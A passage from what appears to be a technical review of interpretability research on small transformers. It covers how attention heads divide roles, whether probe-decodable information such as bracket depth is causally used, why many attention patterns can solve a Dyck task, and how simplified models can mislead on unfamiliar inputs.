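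The retrieval study likewise found no fixed order of development. A head copied values cleanly from epoch 1 in one run, but not until epoch 93 in another. Attention to the right place reached the threshold for "clean" between epochs 17 and 131 in five runs. The sixth run never reached it but still solved the task, so a head's role can be useful long before it meets a chosen threshold.

### Where each role appeared

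The counting and name tasks suggest that heads divide the work when a single attention pattern isn't enough for the task. One pattern is enough to compare two counts, and many heads in the counting task learned the same average. Adhikari's name task needed more than one pattern, and the two heads did different parts of the work. This explanation is based on only a few models, and it doesn't predict how often training will spread a single job over several heads.

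| Role | Where it appeared | Conditions | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying one input | Grid model, possibly head 2; quotation-mark head of Gao and colleagues | The output position needs an item stored elsewhere | Freed attention on the grid; mean ablation and patching for quotation marks |
| Averaging | Bracket head 0.0; counting heads of Zsámboki and colleagues; list-depth head of Gao and colleagues | A count or a share determines the answer | Causal scrubbing; changed attention weights; predicted errors |
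| Checking a condition | Bracket heads 2.0 and 2.1; layer-4 head of Gao and colleagues | An earlier part has already computed a measure or a test result | Causal scrubbing; predicted errors |
| Matching | Layer-2 retrieval heads; induction heads of Wang and colleagues; adjacency head of Ivanitskiy and colleagues | The input lists the relevant pairs or repeats a sequence | Ablation for retrieval and induction; only attention and direct contributions for mazes |
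| Comparing | Head 1 of Adhikari's two-head model | Two candidates remain and one attention pattern can't separate them | Output directions; failure of a one-head model |

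## When readable information or a clear attention pattern misleads

Some of the head roles above rest mainly on an attention pattern or a probe score, and either can mislead because a model may not use everything that a probe can read. Information is decodable if a probe can read it from the model's vectors, and used if altering it changes the output. In the grid model, for example, the vector at the first position still contains the embedding of x after attention, so a probe there could recover x. But the model produces its answer at the third position and has no further attention layer, so changing the first position's vector at that stage can't affect the answer.

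The difference is harder to see at the output position, where the MLP could use any part of the vector. Researchers have studied it with Dyck languages, which consist of balanced strings with one or more types of bracket. A closing bracket must match the most recent opening bracket that is still open, known as the top of the stack, so "([])" belongs to the language and "([)]" doesn't. The models below predict the next bracket, whereas the 2022 bracket classifier labelled whole strings. To close a bracket correctly, a model needs to know the type of bracket at the top of the stack. It may also track the nesting depth, which is the number of open brackets. After "([", the depth is 2 and the top of the stack is "[".

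### Readable depth and one decisive attention link

In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained transformers with two layers and one head per layer. The basic task had 20 bracket types and a maximum depth of 10, and four harder versions had up to 40 types or a depth of up to 18. The models trained on the basic task were 98.2% to 100% accurate on closing brackets at least 10 positions after their partners.

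The researchers trained linear probes on the vectors after the final layer. Predicted and true nesting depth had a correlation of 0.67, and the depth signal was already strong after 5,000 of the 500,000 training steps. A second probe predicted the distance between two brackets in the tree formed by their nesting. This distance was much less readable, with a correlation of 0.35 and squared errors larger than those from always guessing the average.

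To test whether the models use this information, Sharma and colleagues removed the directions that the probes had found. If the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors spanning those directions, the altered vector is

h′ = h − U Uᵀ h

Removing the depth directions did not reduce accuracy on the harder versions. For distance, the probe's directions were compared with the same number of random directions in the basic model, whose vectors have 64 dimensions.

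| Directions removed | Points lost, probe's directions | Points lost, random directions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0 | 19.7 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 30.1 |
| 8 | 1.5 | 48.5 |
| 16 | 31.6 | 62.5 |
| 32 | 45.8 | 75.1 |

The random column shows that the model does not tolerate every small removal. Sharma and colleagues go too far when they also argue that the larger removals rule out a use of distance spread over many dimensions. They reason that removing the probe's directions always does less harm than removing random ones, but removing 16 of the probe's directions still lowered performance by 32 points on average, with a standard deviation of 45.

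The attention pattern gave a much clearer result. The second layer's head put about 98% or more of its attention on the top of the stack, whereas evenly spread attention would have put less than 2% there. When the researchers blocked that single link, accuracy on the harder versions fell by 96.7 points. Blocking a random link lowered accuracy by 1.4 points, though this is an easy comparison because a random link carries almost no attention. The 96.7-point drop is convincing without that comparison. The softmax redistributes the blocked attention among the other positions, and the model evidently has no other route to the right bracket type.

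Sharma and colleagues used activation patching to find when an opening bracket's type reaches the position where the model predicts the closing bracket. They changed the opening bracket's type, kept the cases where the model then predicted the wrong closing bracket, and inserted vectors from the original string one stage at a time. At the prediction position, inserting the original vector before the second layer's attention restored none of the correct answers, while inserting it after that attention restored all of them. As they acknowledge, the full recovery was guaranteed because no later step moves information between positions. The lack of recovery at the earlier stage is the informative result, since it means the earlier layer had not already supplied what the prediction needs.

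Depth may still matter earlier in the model. The probes read vectors from after the last attention step. If the researchers removed the directions at that point too, as their description suggests, depth could already have helped the head find the top of the stack. They tested this by removing the probes' directions from the head's queries and keys. The head's attention to the top of the stack fell by 0.78 with 8 directions removed and by 0.89 with 32, and they concluded that the attention mechanism probably uses the information the probes read. But they report no random control for this test, and removing any 32 of the 64 dimensions might disrupt attention. The safest conclusion is that the model's last steps don't need the depth directions.

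The decisive link can also be in different layers in different training runs. In one further run, the model solved the bracket task with attention in the first layer instead. The researchers also trained models to match a verb to its subject. Blocking the second layer's link between the two reduced accuracy to chance in three of four runs, but in the fourth they had to block the link in both layers to get the same result. They caution that their models are very small and that each answer depends on a single earlier token, which may favour one sharp link over computation spread across many parts.

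### What removing a direction can miss

Information can remain in a vector after we remove the direction a probe reads. *Refit the Probe* gives the example of a vector that stores the same value twice, (y, y). If a probe reads the first coordinate, deleting that coordinate leaves (0, y), from which a newly trained probe can still read y. A model that reads the first coordinate then fails even though y is still available, while the output of a model that reads the second doesn't change, so y looks unused. Neither result shows whether the model needs y.

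The paper found this problem in real models, including four-layer transformers that had to output the current depth of a bracket string. Removing one probe direction lowered accuracy by close to a third, yet a new probe could still read depth perfectly from the altered vectors. On another task, where the model had to state whether the sequence so far contained an odd number of 1s, removing one direction lowered accuracy by less than 5%, which would normally suggest that the model ignores the information.

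The information that had looked unused proved essential when a more thorough method was used to remove it. This method removes one direction, trains a new probe on what is left, removes that probe's direction and repeats. After 32 rounds on the bracket task, the transformer lost 83% of its accuracy above chance, compared with 4% for 32 random directions. On the odd-or-even task, the loss was 94% after nearly 100 directions were removed, compared with 0.1% for random ones.

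This doesn't contradict the result for depth in Sharma and colleagues' models, because those models had to output a bracket, while the models in *Refit the Probe* had to output depth itself and so needed it. But it does mean that a small effect from removing a few directions is weak evidence, and Sharma and colleagues don't report training new probes on their altered vectors.

Repeated removal has limits too. On the bracket task, removing 100 of the 128 dimensions still left a new probe with 31% accuracy, well above the 9% expected by chance, and removing 100 random directions eliminated 59% of the transformer's accuracy above chance. The model might also store the information in a nonlinear form that no linear probe can read. One run on Mamba, which isn't a transformer, came closer to a convincing null result. Removing 23 directions left a new probe at chance on the odd-or-even task, and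 the model still answered as well as before.

Probes can also understate a component's importance. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied a transformer that counts shapes in images. In its middle layers, probes on the patches that contain shapes read the total count poorly. Yet copying one such patch's vector from a two-shape image into a one-shape image changed the answer from 1 to 2. In the final layers, the probes were more than 90% accurate, but the same swap had no effect. The model takes its answer from a separate summary token, so the patches' contents no longer mattered by then, like the x left at the grid model's first position. Large language models show a similar mismatch. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) changed only 6% of a model's true-or-false answers by removing features that mattered to a probe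 alone. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model changed up to 27%.

### Why many attention patterns can solve one task

Sharma and colleagues' head had an easily interpreted attention pattern, and blocking the link confirmed the interpretation. The pattern alone would not have been enough to establish it. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) proved in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* that very different patterns can solve the same bracket task.

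A head that detects unmatched brackets can ignore matched pairs, but it can also attend to them and write contributions that cancel. For example, in the string "[()", the head's OV circuit could write the vector a for "[", b for "(" and −b for ")", so the contributions of "(" and ")" cancel if the head attends to them equally.

| Attention on "[" | Attention on "(" | Attention on ")" | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
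| 1 | 0 | 0 | a |
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | a/3 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2a |

The models in the proof rescale the attention output to a fixed length, so all three rows lead to the same vector. The contributions from "(" and ")" can cancel even if their attention weights differ. With weights of 0.6 and 0.2, they would cancel if the OV circuit wrote −3b for ")". The 2022 bracket classifier's first head also attends almost evenly and writes nearly opposite vectors for opening and closing brackets.

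Wen and colleagues call the requirement the balance condition. Let o and c be an opening bracket and its matching closing bracket, and let q and q′ be any two closing brackets from whose positions the head might read. With e for the vectors that the first layer supplies, the condition is

(e_o − e_c)ᵀ W_Kᵀ W_Q (e_q − e_q′) = 0

The condition requires the score for o minus the score for c to be the same whichever closing bracket the head reads from. A fixed difference in scores gives a fixed ratio of attention weights (a difference of 1.1 gives a ratio of about 3), so a single pair of value vectors can cancel every time. Many patterns satisfy the condition, including even attention, because it doesn't determine how much attention the pair receives in total.

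A model that is correct at every length needs balance, meaning that matched pairs leave no remainder. Inserting the same matched pair into a string many times doesn't change the correct next closing bracket, but any remainders add up. If each pair leaves a remainder of length 0.01 and the rest of the string contributes a vector of length 1, a thousand pairs add a remainder of length 10. After rescaling, the output mostly reflects the inserted pairs, and with enough of them the model can no longer identify which bracket is unmatched.

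The proof makes several assumptions:

- The model has two layers, and the first supplies only each bracket's type and depth.
- The rescaling works on vectors of any length, however small.
- The model reaches the lowest possible squared-error loss for strings of every length.
- Every bracket's value vector is nonzero after subtraction of its mean.

The assumption about the first layer is restrictive, but it doesn't weaken the warning about attention patterns, because a less restricted first layer would only allow more solutions. The proof that balance is also sufficient relies on a specially constructed model with a six-layer MLP after the attention. For models trained on strings of a limited length N, Wen and colleagues prove an approximate version where the permitted remainder shrinks in proportion to 1/N.

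Ordinary training also produces varied patterns. The researchers trained two-layer, one-head models on strings with two bracket types, a maximum depth of 4 and a length below 28. All were at least 97% accurate. For each pair of models, the researchers summed the squared differences between the attention weights on one 16-bracket string. Across 40 random starting points, this sum averaged 2.20 for models with positional embeddings and 2.27 for those without, compared with 2.85 for random patterns. The average fell to 0.24 when they fixed the first layer's output to a simple form, so much of the variety depends on what the first layer supplies. Models forced to attend evenly were more than 99% accurate.

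Sharma and colleagues' models concentrated on the top of the stack instead, perhaps because there were more bracket types. To cancel matched pairs while keeping unmatched brackets distinct, the value vectors must separate combinations of type and depth. Two types and 4 depths give 8 combinations, but 20 types and 10 depths give 200, which must be separated in vectors of at most 64 dimensions. Neither study tested this explanation.

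Models that came closer to balance also tended to be more accurate on longer strings of 400 to 500 brackets. When Wen and colleagues penalised models during training for changing their predictions when a balanced prefix was added, both balance and accuracy on long strings improved. Balance depends on what a head writes as well as where it attends, so an attention plot can't show it.

### A simplified model that matches only on familiar inputs

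A description of a head may hold only for the inputs on which it was tested. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer, one-head models on strings with 20 bracket types and a maximum nesting depth of 10. The models were nearly perfect on new arrangements of brackets but about 75% accurate on more deeply nested strings.

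The researchers then simplified the second layer's head. They collected its queries and keys on 1,000 training strings and kept only the directions along which these vectors varied most. With four of the 32 directions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar arrangements. On new arrangements it often differed, although the original still answered almost perfectly. With eight directions, it failed on some strings at depths 11 and 12 that the original handled, so anyone who had studied only the simplified version would have underestimated the original.

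Directions with little variation can still matter on unusual inputs. Suppose a head's keys separate odd from even depths along a high-variation direction and depth 4 from depth 6 along a low-variation one. Dropping the low-variation direction does no harm if only one even-depth bracket is a plausible target, but the head can choose wrongly when brackets at depths 4 and 6 compete. Consistent with this, many of the models' errors on deeper strings involved attention to a bracket two levels too high or too low.

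Another simplification, which replaced the attention pattern with a weight of 1 on the highest-scoring position and 0 elsewhere, failed in the opposite direction. It matched the original on new arrangements but was slightly more accurate on deeper strings. On those strings, the original often attended to the right bracket but also gave too much attention to others, and the simplification removed this fault.

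Friedman and colleagues found a similar problem in models trained on Java code. They simplified one attention head at a time, keeping 16 of its 64 query and key dimensions. When they simplified a head that seemed to copy repeated words, the model agreed with the original on 75% of repeated-word predictions in Java, but on as few as 61% in unfamiliar programming languages. Agreement did not drop noticeably on more deeply nested Java, so not every change of input exposes a simplification's flaws. The researchers studied only small models and did not simplify several parts at once.

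The grid model with fixed attention and the rule with two filters are also simplifications. They carry less of this risk because the 12,769 pairs are all the inputs the task allows. But the model was trained on only half of those pairs, and neither Heimersheim and Hobbhahn nor Goldstein reports how well their explanations match the model on the other half alone.

### Changing y inside the grid model

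The grid model must use some of the information about y in resid_mid, because its output changes with y in most rows. It is not known whether the MLP uses the same part of the vector as the linear probe that recovered y for 78% of pairs. A direct test would be to alter y in the part the probe uses, after predicting which labels should change, and check the results against the predictions.

Removing everything that this probe reads could delete most of the vector, so replacing y in a few dimensions would be more informative. Researchers could train a probe that predicts y as a number from, say, one to eight directions. Let U hold those directions, and let r(x, y) be resid_mid for a given pair. To change y to y′ only where the probe reads it, they would run the MLP on

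r(x, y) + U Uᵀ [r(x, y′) − r(x, y)]

and compare the answer with the model's normal answer for (x, y′). Casper's labelling rule shows what to expect if the swap changes y successfully.

| Row | y changed from 10 to 40 | y changed from 40 to 70 |
|---|---|---|
| x = 16 | stays in class 1 | class 1 to class 0 |
| x = 30 | class 0 to class 1 | stays in class 1 |
| x = 98 | class 1 to class 0 | stays in class 0 |
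| x = 111 | stays in class 0 | stays in class 0 |

The same change from 10 to 40 should have a different result in each row, so a swap that just pushed every input towards one class would fail. The score should count pairs whose labels should change separately from pairs whose labels should stay the same, because a swap with no effect would get all of the second group right. An equal number of random directions would provide a control.

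The researchers would also need to make the opposite swap, taking everything from r(x, y′) except the part along U. If the labels follow y′ only in the first swap, the probe's directions contain the information about y that the MLP uses. If the labels follow y′ only in the opposite swap, the probe reads a version of y that the MLP doesn't use. If each swap changes some labels, the information is probably spread across both parts.

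Swapping the whole contribution of y would be a less informative test of the probe. With attention fixed, x and y contribute separately to resid_mid, so the swap produces exactly the vector for (x, y′) and the test can't fail. In the original model, where attention varies, the same swap would test whether the model depends on information about y carried by the changing attention weights. If the swap often gave the wrong label, the model would depend on that information, as one might expect from Goldstein's hypothesis about head 2.

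A partial swap can also mislead by creating a vector that the model does not normally produce, as Heimersheim and Hobbhahn's larger shifts of resid_mid probably did. Makelov and colleagues (2024), cited in *Refit the Probe*, showed that changing a few directions can produce the expected answer through a normally inactive pathway. Researchers could reduce these risks by starting with nearby values of y on either side of a cutoff, such as 19 and 22 in row 30, and checking that the probe for x still gives the original row.
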